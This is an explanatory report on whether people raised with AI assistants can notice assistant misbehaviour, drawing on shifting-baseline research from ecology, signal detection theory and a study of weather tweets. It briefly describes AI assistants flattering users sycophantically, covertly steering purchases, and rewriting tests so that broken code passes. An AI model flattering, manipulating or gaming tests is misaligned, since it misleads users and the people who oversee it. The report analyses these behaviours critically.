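# Shifting baselines and whether people raised with AI can notice when it misbehaves

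## The claim about people raised with AI, and the terms it needs

A shifting baseline is a gradual change in what people accept as normal, caused by a lack of experience, memory or knowledge of earlier conditions. The idea comes from research on fisheries and on children's view of nature, where it explains how large losses can cause little alarm. Several writers have recently applied it, or a similar idea, to AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks on request. They worry that people who grow up using assistants may have nothing to compare them with, and so may not notice if an assistant is worse than it should be or steers its users.

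Suppose a girl starts school in 2024 and uses an AI assistant for her homework from the first year. By fifteen, she has shown it several hundred pieces of writing, and nearly every reply has begun with praise, only some of it deserved. A teacher who learned to write from an editor's corrections would find this odd within days, but the girl has no reason to. She has never needed to work out which praise she had earned.

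Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery that the situation does not warrant. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), a paper on chatbots and delusional beliefs, traces it to the way developers train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, and training makes the highly rated kinds of reply more frequent. People tend to rate agreeable replies highly. If the girl switched to a rival product, she would therefore probably find it similarly sycophantic.

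Some teenagers do object to chatbot flattery. *Generation Vector*, Berry's essay on people born after about 2007, quotes Sarah, a 17-year-old: "You can't have something always telling you that you are right." She attributes the flattery to how ChatGPT is made and to the aim of bringing people back. Her objection rests on a principle about what people need to hear, not on a memory of blunter software.

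### Where the idea comes from

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly introduced the phrase "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. He argued that fisheries experts treated the size of fish stocks at the start of their own careers as natural and measured later losses from there. Each new cohort started with smaller stocks, so it saw only a modest part of the total decline. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly recalled that he wrote the essay quickly to fill a page in a journal after another contributor failed to deliver. He based the argument on his general knowledge of the field, and the tests came later. He afterwards extended the idea beyond fisheries in The Solutions Journal, writing that every generation starts by assessing "the state of the world and society around it" and measures later change from that.

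The psychologist Peter Kahn reached a similar view by talking to children. According to the University of Washington's *World gets bleaker for our children, contends psychologist*, it began with a study of Black children in Houston, where Kahn often woke to the smell of the oil refineries. The children woke to the same smell, yet many told him that Houston had no pollution. He named the effect environmental generational amnesia. *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (Kahn, 2026) defines it as each generation basing its idea of a normal natural world on the environment of its childhood, so that each successive generation takes a poorer world as normal. Kahn says that people understand at some point that the baseline is wrong, "but you don't understand it at a visceral level." On this account, a person can know a fact about the past and still not react to the present as someone who remembers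 the past would.

*Shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2018) gives the most useful modern definition for this report. Under this definition, people's "accepted thresholds for environmental conditions" keep falling because new generations, lacking past information or experience, accept the situation they grew up in. Since the definition mentions information as well as experience, it excludes someone who never saw the old fish stocks but has good records of them.

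Shifting baselines take two forms. In generational amnesia, younger people do not know past conditions because they never experienced them. In personal amnesia, people who experienced past conditions forget them and take the present as normal. The girl with the flattering assistant would be a case of generational amnesia. EDUCAUSE Review's *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (2026) describes something close to personal amnesia. In it, a teacher describes students who began by using AI as a writing aid and grew more dependent on it over three years, so gradually that they did not notice. This is one teacher's impression, and it concerns the students' own habits more than the quality of the tool. Still, these students had once written without AI, and that experience did not seem to alert them to the change.

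### Which people, and what kind of misbehaviour

AI-native people are those raised with AI assistants in ordinary use, with no adult or school experience of life without them. The pre-AI cohort is people who reached adulthood before assistants came into ordinary use in late 2022. Today's teenagers fit neither definition. Sarah, for example, was thirteen or fourteen when ChatGPT appeared and had been through primary school without it. A child who started school at five in the autumn of 2022 is about nine at the end of 2026, so the strictly AI-native are still young children. Anyone who tests or interviews teenagers now is studying a group between the two.

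Writers set the generational boundary at quite different dates. Berry's generation starts with births around 2007. Walther's *How the Last Analog Generation Can Shape AI* (2026) places the last people with analog formative years before the mid-1990s, and describes a childhood of paper dictionaries and getting lost on the way home. That boundary has more to do with the internet and the smartphone than with AI, so a difference between people on either side of it could come from any of the three.

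A difference between generations could also come from age. A cohort effect is a difference caused by when people were born, rather than by their age or the year of the test. If 15-year-olds in 2026 fail to notice flattery from AI more often than 45-year-olds do, the reason may be their age. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to repeat the tests over several years and compare different cohorts at the same age.

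Misbehaviour here covers assistant behaviour of three kinds:

- Degraded behaviour is worse than it was or should be. An assistant that used to work through a sum and now guesses is degraded.
- Manipulative behaviour steers the user covertly, as when a shopping assistant favours products whose sellers have paid for it and does not disclose the payment.
- Misaligned behaviour pursues aims that the users or makers did not intend. A coding assistant that rewrites the tests so that a broken program passes them is misaligned.

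The categories overlap, and flattery can belong to all of them. The feedback the girl gets is degraded whatever the cause. If the company tuned the praise to keep her coming back, it is also manipulative. If the company wanted honest feedback and its training method produced flattery anyway, it is misaligned. She would see the same replies in each case, because the cases differ in what the company intended. A person can therefore notice that something is wrong with an assistant without knowing which kind of problem it is.

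### The argument in four premises

A reference point is whatever a person compares present conditions with when judging whether something is wrong. With that term the worry becomes an argument:

1. AI assistants change slowly for the worse in some respect.
2. People judge an assistant against their recent experience.
3. Newcomers start from the worsened state and take it as normal.
4. No other way of noticing makes up for the missing comparison.

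Therefore misbehaviour goes unnoticed, and what goes unnoticed goes unopposed.

The claim depends on all four premises. The first includes the words "in some respect" because assistants have become far more capable since 2022, and an assistant can grow more accurate and more flattering at the same time. Where assistants improve, the same psychology should raise people's standards, so a child who starts with a reliable assistant will have less patience with invented facts than someone who remembers the assistants of 2023.

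The flattery case does not fit premise 1 well. The girl's assistant did not get worse over the years; it flattered her from the first day. She lacks the feedback people got before assistants existed. Much of the writing treats two different worries as one. The first is slow decline, in which assistants get worse from one version to the next. The second is replacement, in which assistants take the place of something better and the next generation never experiences the original. Berry is describing replacement when he says young people have "no baseline of productive living friction", meaning difficulty that builds ability, such as struggling to phrase a half-formed thought. Memories of life before AI help only against replacement. A 25-year-old who has used assistants since childhood and remembers last year's version is as well placed to notice slow decline as someone who grew up without them.

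Premise 2 raises a different problem. If people judge only against *recent* experience, the pre-AI cohort adapts too, and within a few years its members are no better at noticing misbehavior than anyone else. The argument would still hold, but it would apply to everybody. AI-native people are especially exposed only if early experience has a lasting effect. Berry takes this idea from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who held that early impressions "tend to coalesce into a natural view of the world" and that people stay oriented by them even while rejecting them. The claim about AI-native people therefore depends on how long older people keep an old reference point, which a study could measure.

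The final step, that people won't oppose misbehaviour they don't notice, is safe enough. But people may also notice misbehaviour and do nothing. One reason is the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option applies if one does nothing. For example, a user may find the praise tiresome but never open the settings.

### Four ways of noticing

Premise 4 is the boldest of the four because people have several ways to find out that something is wrong. The girl could compare the praise with what she remembers from the past. She could check it against the facts, since the assistant rated the essay as excellent and the examiner gave it 48%. She could compare it with another assistant's or person's verdict. Or she could apply a rule, such as that a reviewer who never finds fault is no use.

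People need to remember life before AI only if they are comparing the present with that past. Sarah's objection is based on a rule instead. James, 19, another of Berry's teenagers, describes music and English teachers using AI to make class materials, and worksheets that arrived with the answers already filled in. James thinks the teachers "don't understand the difference between good and bad AI". James is comparing assistants, and noticed a fault that teachers from the pre-AI cohort had missed. Heavy use can evidently teach people what to look for. Berry also warns that researchers have repeatedly contested the older theory that growing up with computers gave "digital natives" a different kind of mind. Neither James nor Sarah is AI-native in the strict sense, and quotations in an essay can't show how common any of this is, but they do show that people can notice faults without a long memory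 of life before AI.

Each of the other ways of noticing misbehavior can also fail. Checking against facts is difficult when there is no clear result, such as an exam mark, to check against, as when someone asks whether a friend treated them unfairly. Comparing an assistant with a rival reveals little if both were trained in similar ways. Comparison with other people works only if their standards haven't shifted too. People usually have to be taught a rule, and Kahn's remark about visceral understanding suggests that a learned rule may prompt a weaker reaction than a memory does. Premise 4 requires all of these to fail at once, or at least often enough.

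### Separating the threshold from the skill

"Failing to notice" can mean that a user can't tell a flattering reply from an honest one, or that the user can tell them apart but thinks the flattering one is fine. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, measures each with a separate number.

Suppose researchers show someone a mixture of good and bad replies, having settled beforehand which are which, and ask for a verdict on each. The hit rate is the share of bad replies that the person flags. The false alarm rate is the share of good replies that the person flags by mistake. From these come

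d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. The model assumes that good and bad replies each produce a bell-shaped spread of impressions, equally wide, and that the person flags everything beyond some point. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two bell curves: how well the person can tell misbehaviour from normal behaviour. The threshold, c, is how much evidence the person needs before calling something misbehaviour. Zero is neutral and higher values mean a more tolerant user.

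A user with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of about 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a c of 0. Rearranging the formulas gives z(hits) = d′/2 − c and z(false alarms) = −d′/2 − c, which show how the rates change when d′ or c changes. If c rises to 0.8 and d′ stays the same, z(hits) is 0.84 − 0.8 = 0.04, or about 52% hits, and z(false alarms) is −0.84 − 0.8 = −1.64, or about 5% false alarms. If d′ falls to 0.5 and c stays at 0, the user has about 60% hits and 40% false alarms. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 1,000 replies, of which 100 are bad.

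| User | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms | Bad replies caught (of 100) | Good replies flagged (of 900) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 80 | 180 |
| Raised threshold | 1.68 | 0.8 | 52% | 5% | 52 | 45 |
| Reduced sensitivity | 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 60 | 361 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.8 | 29% | 15% | 29 | 132 |

A shifted baseline should show up as a raised threshold, with the user regarding a good deal of flattery as ordinary and objecting only to extreme cases. (Soga and Gaston write of thresholds *falling* because they mean the lowest condition people will accept. As that falls, people need more evidence before they object.) Lost skill should show up as reduced sensitivity. The user with the raised threshold complains rarely, and about half of those complaints are right. The user with reduced sensitivity complains constantly, and only about one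 in seven of those complaints is right, so a company would learn very little from them.

The remedies differ as well. A tolerant user who learns what honest feedback looks like can go back to catching 80% of the bad replies without any new skill. An unskilled user gains much less from becoming more suspicious, because catching 80% of the bad replies would mean also flagging about 63% of the good ones.

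Many experiments report only how many people caught the problem. On that measure, the user with reduced sensitivity (60%) looks better than the user with the raised threshold (52%). Without false alarm rates, then, researchers cannot distinguish a shifted baseline from a lost skill, and they may rank people in the wrong order.

The division between d′ and c is probably less clear in practice. Someone who has never received an unflattering comment may lack practice in telling earned praise from unearned praise. If so, growing up with a flattering assistant would both lower d′ and raise c, as in the last row. The calculation also requires agreement on which replies are bad, which is easier to reach for a false date than for an overgenerous compliment.

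### Who has made the claim about AI

The papers closest to the argument date from 2026 and are conceptual. They propose mechanisms and vocabulary but report no tests of AI-native people. Most are about changes in users, so they contain little about premise 1, the claim that assistants themselves slowly get worse.

This is clearest in *The Generational Long View of AI* (Mahajan, 2026), which starts by asking what happens if AI systems become "remarkably successful". Mahajan's answer is "silent cognitive erosion", a gradual and often unnoticed process in which reliance on AI may weaken the capacities that people and institutions need for independent judgment and oversight. The erosion is silent because efficiency and convenience keep improving while it happens. This bears on premise 4 because fewer people could tell if an assistant did go wrong. Mahajan describes the framework as heuristic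 and non-predictive.

Westerbeek (2026), in *How AI is rewiring the human brain*, makes the generational claim more directly. It follows five generations, from the Baby Boomers, who learned from libraries and long texts, to Generation Alpha, for whom generative AI is the default. Westerbeek lists detecting manipulation among the skills that effortful learning trains. In signal detection terms, this is a prediction about sensitivity. The girl in the example would miss the flattery because she has had too little practice judging for herself, and a good memory of the past would not by itself fix that. Westerbeek concedes that neuroscience and psychology offer no simple verdicts here.

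Šucha (2026) presents the most testable version of the claim in *The silent accumulation*, which the journal labels "Hypothesis and Theory". Šucha compares AI systems to traces of lead in drinking water, because each may fall below the level at which regulators act while the sum may still do harm. Exposure has five dimensions, including the stage of life at which it happens. For each proposed harm, Šucha separates what studies have found from plausible mechanisms and from speculation. One of the mechanisms, "emotional calibration drift", is very nearly a shifting baseline. Long exposure to amplified emotional content would change people's expectations, so ordinary experience would satisfy them less. Šucha also names results that would count against the speculation. For example, the hypothesis about attention would lose support if long-term studies found no change beyond what people's pre-existing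 traits explain, or if the changes proved fully reversible. Šucha grants that the analogy with pollution is imperfect, since people use technology consciously rather than merely absorbing it.

Work on "cognitive drift" deals with the threshold. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, define drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline. Cognitive drift includes changes in how confident people feel and in what they think needs checking, and behavioural drift is the matching change in what they do. They add that drift can spread socially, which matters for premise 4. If one family member stops verifying claims, the standard can fall for the whole household, including those who never use AI, and comparison with other people then loses some of its value. They do not regard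 drift as harmful in itself, since people also drift when they learn. Their framework applies to users of any age, so it supports the argument about everybody more than the one about AI-native people. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) offers a similar account of one user and one system, and acknowledges that no controlled experiment has tested it.

Only *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) bases a hypothesis on childhood baselines, and that hypothesis concerns whether people think AI has a mind. It proposes that younger users are readier to attribute sentience to AI from the outset, while older users, who grew up with a firmer line between persons and machines, find it more unsettling if they come to do so. As premise 3 requires, different starting points produce different reactions to the same system in this hypothesis, but believing a chatbot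 is sentient is very different from overlooking its flattery. There is little research on neighbouring questions either. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the empirical evidence on AI as "still in its infancy" compared with decades of work on screens.

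## The evidence for shifting baselines in ecology

Hardly anyone has tested whether people raised with AI can notice when it misbehaves, but ecologists have tested for shifting baselines in the field since 2005. They interviewed fishers, villagers and birdwatchers about what used to live around them, and the more careful researchers compared the answers with wildlife counts. Older people usually report larger losses than younger people. It is harder to show that a shifted baseline explains this gap, and some recent studies found little or no gap.

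### What a study has to show

If the older fishers in a bay say that fish have become scarce and the younger ones say that nothing much has changed, the young may not know about a real decline, or the old may remember more fish than there were. Interviews alone can't show which explanation is right, because the fishers would give the same answers in both cases.

Papworth and colleagues (2009) set two conditions for identifying shifting baseline syndrome. The environment must have changed enough for people to notice, and researchers must be able to check people's perceptions against records of the change. If people have generational amnesia, everyone should describe the present correctly, but only older or more experienced people should know how it differs from the past. If they have personal amnesia, age should make no difference, because even people who lived through the change believe that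 things were always like this. Jones's 2021 doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, which Papworth supervised, found that few studies meet these conditions.

| Records show | Older people report | Younger people report | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decline | Decline | Little or no change | Generational amnesia |
| Decline | No change | No change | Personal amnesia or change blindness |
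| No change | Decline | No change | Memory illusion |
| Decline | Decline | Decline | Accurate perception |

In change blindness, people never noticed the change, so they had nothing to forget. Researchers often can't distinguish it from personal amnesia through interviews. In a memory illusion, people remember a change that didn't happen.

A survey that asked 45-year-olds and teenagers whether assistants have become more flattering would have the same problem. If the groups disagreed, researchers would need conversations saved from earlier years to tell whether the teenagers didn't know what assistants used to be like or the adults remembered them as less flattering than they were.

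### Fishers

Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) ran the first quantitative test, with 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Fish populations there had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted sites as young fishers did. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young realised that large fish had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

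Part of this gap would exist even if everyone had a perfect memory, because someone who started fishing in 1955 has had fifty years to watch species disappear and far more chances of an exceptional day. The result shows that the old fishers' knowledge had not reached the young, which is the core of generational amnesia, but not that the young would tolerate a further loss that the old would resist.

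Ainsworth, Pitcher and Rotinsulu (2008), in *Evidence of Fishery Depletions and Shifting Cognitive Baselines in Eastern Indonesia*, also found that older fishers in the Raja Ampat archipelago recalled greater abundance than younger ones. They used a fuzzy expert system, a method for turning vague statements into numbers, to build a record of abundance from 1970 onwards, and scaled it with recent government catch data. They estimated that some species may have declined tenfold. But much of the evidence for the decline came from interviews with the fishers, so it can't independently confirm their memories. Jones adds that both this study and the Mexican one assume that age stands in for experience.

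*Fisher perceptions of threats and fisheries decline* (Larsen, Leisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger survey of the same islands that did record fishers' experience. It covered 495 of the most knowledgeable fishers across all 88 coastal villages between 2003 and 2005. Among those with more than 15 years' experience, 77% reported a fall in their catch, compared with 41% of those with less than five years. The newer fishers were less likely to report a decline, as the theory predicts, but many had still noticed one within a few years of starting.

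The fishers of Arraial do Cabo in Brazil come closest to what Pauly described. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older fishers who used beach seines, nets hauled in from the shore, recognised one species of shark as overexploited. Beginners believed that the shark was naturally rare, so they didn't see its scarcity as a sign that anything was wrong. The girl in the earlier example is in much the same position if she notices that her assistant praises everything and assumes that feedback works this way.

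Two studies that Jones describes suggest that conversation between generations doesn't always teach younger people what their environment used to be like. In Bolivia, Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues (2015) interviewed 300 adults in 13 villages and compared their answers with ecological records. Younger people recognised less of the long-term change. Along the Yangtze, Turvey and colleagues (2010) showed people photographs of the baiji, a river dolphin that is probably extinct. Younger people were less likely to know what it was, even in rural communities with strong ties between old and young.

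Barcelona's fishers are an exception. *Shifting baseline syndrome in the fishing community of Barcelona* (Zelli, Legatelois and colleagues, 2025) compared the fishers' accounts of six commercial species with scientific stock assessments. It found no significant discrepancy and concluded that this fishery shows no shifting baseline, though fishers varied in how they perceived the changes.

### Birdwatchers, villagers and reserve staff

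Birds suit this kind of research because long-running counts exist for many species. In a Yorkshire village, Papworth and colleagues compared residents' answers with about 20 years of bird census data. Older residents knew more about how bird numbers had changed and were better at naming the three species that had once been most common. The study also found signs of personal amnesia. Residents who thought nothing had changed tended to name today's common birds as the common birds of the past. Papworth's team also studied bushmeat hunters in two other places, but lacked the wildlife records to draw a conclusion. One round of interviews can't show how fast baselines shift. Moore and colleagues measured that speed using social media posts about the weather.

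In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues asked 330 people in the UK about ten bird species and compared their answers with long-term counts. Older people's answers matched the counts more closely, which Jones and colleagues interpret as generational amnesia.

A missing past does not explain all of this. The questionnaire asked about birds in the present and in the year when the respondent was 18. A 25-year-old therefore had to think back seven years and a 65-year-old 47 years, so the young should have done better if only memory mattered. Knowledge of birds probably explains some of the difference. According to Anthropocene's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), a magazine article on the study, the ability to recognise species by sight predicted people's grasp of population trends even better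 than age did.

The same survey contains rare evidence about what people will accept. For three declining species, older respondents saw a greater need for conservation than younger ones did. Most of the other studies measure only what people know about the past, and a person can know that fish were once plentiful without minding that they are now scarce. The worry about AI is partly that people raised with it will mind its misbehavior less, which in signal detection terms means a higher threshold (c). Questions about the past don't measure that threshold.

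Pauly's original claim was about professionals, for whom the evidence is weakest. For a later chapter of the thesis, Jones asked 44 people who manage, monitor or set targets for birds at English reserves for the current, maximum and target numbers of six species. Answers did not differ significantly between more and less experienced people for any species. The sample was small, but Jones calculated that any difference found in a larger one would be too small to matter much in practice. Reserve staff and volunteers often have counts to consult, and Barcelona's fishers depend on the species they were asked about. Perhaps people who have good information or a strong reason to keep track are less prone to shifting baselines, although neither study tested this.

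### How much depends on age

The strongest evidence against age as the driver comes from the Black Forest in Germany. In *Why do people misperceive long-term environmental change?*, Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues asked 311 people how 18 kinds of tree and bird had changed since they were 18, then compared each answer with the documented change over the same years. Only 34% of the 4,095 answers were accurate. In 1,219 answers, people missed a change, and in 1,110 they saw a change but got its size or direction wrong.

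Age made very little difference to accuracy. People between 30 and 50 were slightly more accurate, and people over 60 were slightly more likely to miss a change. The species mattered far more. Since the 1960s, the capercaillie, a large grouse, has declined by 73%, and the fieldfare, a thrush, by 93%. People tended to be right about the capercaillie and to miss the fieldfare's decline. This may be because the capercaillie gets a lot of press coverage and the fieldfare almost none, though people who said they relied on the media were not noticeably more accurate.

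These figures warrant some caution because the sample was not random, some of the bird records rest partly on expert opinion, and the figures for roughly the last decade are extrapolations. The study also covers only change within each person's adult life, so it tests personal amnesia but not generational amnesia. For the argument about AI, it mainly implies that living through a change does not ensure that people notice it. If that holds for assistants, people who grew up before AI may not be much of a safeguard.

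Haluza and Wagner (2025), in *The Drifting Baseline Syndrome*, surveyed 899 German speakers and found that younger people were generally less likely to recognise changes in biodiversity, though this did not hold across every age group. They propose that baselines drift both up and down over time, rather than falling with each generation. Like most of this research, the survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't separate the effects of age from those of birth cohort.

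The range of ages in a sample also affects the results. When Jones compared the UK with Finland, some of the differences came from samples that covered too narrow a range of experience. A narrow range makes a real relationship look weaker, and Jones estimated that researchers may need up to 45% more people to compensate. Nobody has more than about four years' experience of today's kind of AI assistant, so a study could easily miss an effect of experience.

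Studies of climate perception have similar measurement problems. *A systematic review of studies comparing environmental change perceptions* (Rusere, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) covered 204 papers that compared people's perceptions with weather records, mostly for rainfall and temperature in Africa and Asia. Many reported that the two agreed, but only a small number tested the agreement statistically, and more than 100 did not state what period people were supposed to be recalling. If a farmer has the last five years in mind and the weather station's record covers thirty, agreement between them means little. The review is therefore only weak evidence that people track slow change well.

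### Are older people's memories a sound reference?

The argument about AI assumes that older people know what normal used to be. Old fishers in the Gulf of California were at least right that fish had declined. It is less clear whether fishers in the Seychelles were right. In 2005, 82% of the trap fishers researchers interviewed there said that catches had fallen over ten years, but landing records showed steady or rising catches for most of that time. The fishers may have compared an ordinary day in the present with a memorably good day in the past. Or the records may not have captured a real decline, because fishers had bought bigger engines and left their traps in the water for longer, and the landing sites rarely recorded days when someone caught nothing.

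*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) documents a much larger memory illusion. For at least 70 years, people in at least 60 countries have told pollsters that morality is declining. Yet when pollsters asked about the present, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before, the answers stayed much the same from decade to decade. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest two reasons for the illusion. The present looks bad because people hear more about strangers' bad behaviour than their good behaviour. Unpleasant memories also lose their force faster than pleasant ones, which makes the past look good.

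Adults who remember school before AI could easily make the same mistake. A teacher may remember an editor's searching comments and forget all the essays that came back with a tick and "Well done". The teacher would then overestimate how honest feedback used to be and see more decline than there was. Memory can also err the other way. Jones describes a consistency bias, in which people remember the past as more like the present than it was, and memory conformity, in which they absorb other people's accounts into their own. Essays that teachers marked in 2015 would therefore be a better guide than memory to how flattering an assistant is compared with the teachers of that time.

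### Three causes, and whether AI has them

Soga and Gaston attribute shifting baselines to missing data, lost contact with nature and lost familiarity with it. They treat the decline of nature as a necessary condition rather than a cause, because baselines don't shift if everyone knows about the decline.

Missing data is the most basic cause of shifting baselines. Most European schemes for monitoring biodiversity began late in the twentieth century, when human pressure had already passed half its present level. People without earlier figures have to rely on their own experience. Better records are possible for AI assistants, because a saved conversation shows exactly what the assistant wrote, whereas nobody can go back and inspect past fish stocks. But companies hold most of the conversations and retire old models, so an ordinary user often can't put the same question to last year's version.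 Records are worse for the help that assistants replaced, since hardly anyone wrote down what a tutor told them. Soga and Gaston also concede that even very good data has not always convinced people.

Children spend less time in nature than earlier generations did, partly because there is less of it nearby and partly because they have other things to do. Contact with AI assistants is increasing, so this loss of contact has a parallel only in what assistants replace. A child raised with AI would have plenty of experience with assistants but might have little with the unaided work and human criticism that came before them.

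Soga and Gaston use "lost familiarity" to mean that people know less natural history, such as how to identify plants and animals. Someone who can't tell a fieldfare from a blackbird won't notice that fieldfares have gone. The counterpart for AI is knowledge of the subject an assistant is discussing, because a user who can't follow a proof won't spot a false step in it. This seems the closest of the three parallels, and the British survey gives it some support by linking species recognition to accuracy. It also depends least on age, since a 50-year-old who never learned the mathematics is no better off than a 15-year-old.

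### Feedback loops

Soga and Gaston also describe three ways a shifted baseline could speed up the decline that caused it. They say very little is known about how strong these feedback loops are, and that they knew of no quantitative analysis of the effect on conservation policy. The equivalent feedback loops for AI are even more speculative.

In the first loop, people who tolerate a degraded environment are less motivated to prevent further damage. Users' opinions could affect an AI assistant more directly than fishers' opinions affect a fish stock, because developers use people's ratings to train their models, while fishers' opinions matter only through what fishers and governments then do. If raters come to regard flattery as normal and stop marking it down, the next model may flatter more.

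The second feedback loop involves people's preferences. In north-central Arizona, pine forests have grown unusually dense because people suppressed fires. Nearby residents were less likely than others to agree to thinning them, and the researchers inferred that a healthy forest looked wrong to people used to a dense one. Users accustomed to constant praise might similarly find an honest assistant cold and ask for the old one back. A company trying to correct the problem would then meet resistance from the people it was trying to help.

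Shifting baselines can also affect conservation targets. Historical records show human activity on the Dogger Bank, a shallow area of the North Sea, from before the sixteenth century, along with long declines in fish. Officials nevertheless set conservation targets there using only present-day data. Such targets are easier to meet, and meeting them makes people complacent. An AI developer that compares each new model only with the previous one would be doing something similar, because a series of small declines could pass every check and add up to a large one. The developer could avoid this problem by also running a fixed set of tests on every model.

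### When conditions improve

Soga and Gaston note that baselines can also shift as an environment recovers, which ecologists call lifting baselines. Jones describes a case in rural Scotland where local people passionately opposed turning moorland back into woodland. A generation later, local people stopped the woodland's trees from being harvested.

People can also fail to notice gains. The Black Forest respondents missed increases more often than declines, and the red kite, a bird of prey, had multiplied about nineteenfold in the region since the 1960s. For AI this is partly reassuring, because users who take today's accuracy for granted should object if it declines. But high standards in one respect may not carry over to another. The same respondents were right about the capercaillie and wrong about the fieldfare, and an assistant's users could become very demanding about arithmetic while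 growing used to flattery.

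## How a moving reference point hides slow change

Interviews with fishers and birdwatchers can show that people misjudge the past, but not how quickly their idea of normal changes. The claim about people raised with AI depends heavily on that speed, because adults who adjust within a few years would soon judge assistants much as newcomers do.

The best estimate of how quickly a reference point moves comes from research on the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter posts to estimate that an unusual temperature stops seeming unusual after about five years.

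### Two billion posts about the weather

The team collected every tweet from March 2014 to November 2016 with a location in the continental United States, which came to 2.18 billion tweets from 12.8 million users. They classed a tweet as about the weather if it contained any word from a set list, and checked this method by hand on 6,000 tweets. Then they counted the weather tweets for each county and week, assuming that people comment more on weather that surprises them.

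The researchers compared each week's temperature with a fixed standard, the county's average for the same week of the year in 1981–1990. The difference is called an anomaly. By 2014 some places and seasons had warmed considerably since the 1980s, while others had hardly changed or had cooled. Two counties could therefore have equally unusual weeks by the 1980s standard, although one had seen many such weeks recently and the other none. If people get used to unusual weather, people in the first county should tweet about it less. The comparison accounted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and any lasting differences between counties.

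Moore and colleagues fitted a distributed lag model, a regression that estimates a separate effect for each of 15 past years, to find out how far back experience matters. Suppose a cold week this year produces extra weather tweets, but a cold week three years ago reduces the number people post this year. The reduction shows that people have partly got used to the cold, and its size measures how much that earlier year counts.

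In the coldest quarter of the data, people at first commented more when a week was 3°C colder than the old average. Cold anomalies from two to eight years earlier reduced comment, and after more than five such years in a row the extra comment was gone. Unusual heat in hot, humid weeks seemed to lose its novelty even faster, but that estimate is less precise, and it became smaller and much more uncertain when the team included dry places.

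The lag effects yield a formula for the baseline people appear to use:

baseline = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈

Here T₂ is the temperature two years ago, T₃ the temperature three years ago, and so on. Each weight w is that year's share of the total lag effect, so the weights add up to one. Temperatures from two to four years ago accounted for a particularly large share.

Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline to 40 high-emissions climate simulations of the rest of the century. The warming is very large relative to a fixed 1981–2010 baseline, but with the moving baseline, a typical year is only slightly warmer than people would expect, and 26% of years are cooler than expected.

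### People stopped remarking on the harm but still felt it

Moore and colleagues also tested whether people had stopped commenting on extreme temperatures because they had adapted, for instance by buying better coats or air conditioners. They measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, using two standard methods for scoring words as positive or negative. Extreme cold and humid heat made these tweets more negative. The team found no sign that this effect weakened after five to ten years of continuous exposure, even though people's expectations had changed.

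For this reason, an AI company that judges its assistant by the number of complaints could make a serious mistake. Complaints about a fault might die away within a few years while the fault went on doing the same damage. In signal detection terms, the pattern in the tweets looks more like a raised threshold (c) than reduced sensitivity (d′), since people's moods still responded to the temperature. But tweets measure neither directly, because someone may notice the cold and think it too ordinary to mention.

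The comparison fits some faults better than others. Humid heat is unpleasant whether or not people expect it, and so is an assistant that wastes an evening with wrong instructions. But unearned praise is mostly pleasant. The girl whose assistant praises all her homework would probably not be in a worse mood because of it, so measuring mood would also miss the harm, which would show up in her writing, if anywhere.

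The study is also a limited measure of individual memory, because it did not follow the same people for 15 years. The team inferred the effect of past weather by comparing places with different histories, and some of the people tweeting must have moved there recently. News coverage may also account for part of the result. Media organisations wrote less than 5% of the tweets in a sample the team inspected, but editors may lose interest in a cold spell, and ordinary users may then tweet about it less. Moore and colleagues add that their findings cover only average temperatures, and that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires. By analogy, people may get used to a slow rise in an assistant's flattery more easily than to an assistant giving someone dangerous medical advice.

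It is also unclear how to convert five years of weather into time spent with an assistant. The last week of March comes once a year, so five years of unusual weather in that week is only five experiences of it, while a regular user of an assistant may have hundreds of exchanges in a month. Tweets about the weather can't show whether people adjust according to the number of experiences or the calendar. People could get used to a change in an assistant within weeks if the number of experiences matters, but it could take years if the calendar does.

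### A simple model

A short calculation shows how a moving reference point can hide a large loss. Call the present quality of an assistant x and the user's reference point b. Each year the reference moves a fraction α of the way towards present quality, while quality falls by r points. The gap between them, g = b − x, is how much worse the assistant seems than it should be. From one year to the next it changes as follows:

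g(t+1) = (1 − α)g(t) + r

The first term is the part of the old gap that the user has not yet got used to, and the second is the new decline. The gap grows until the amount the user gets used to each year, αg, equals the amount the assistant loses, r, so it settles at r/α.

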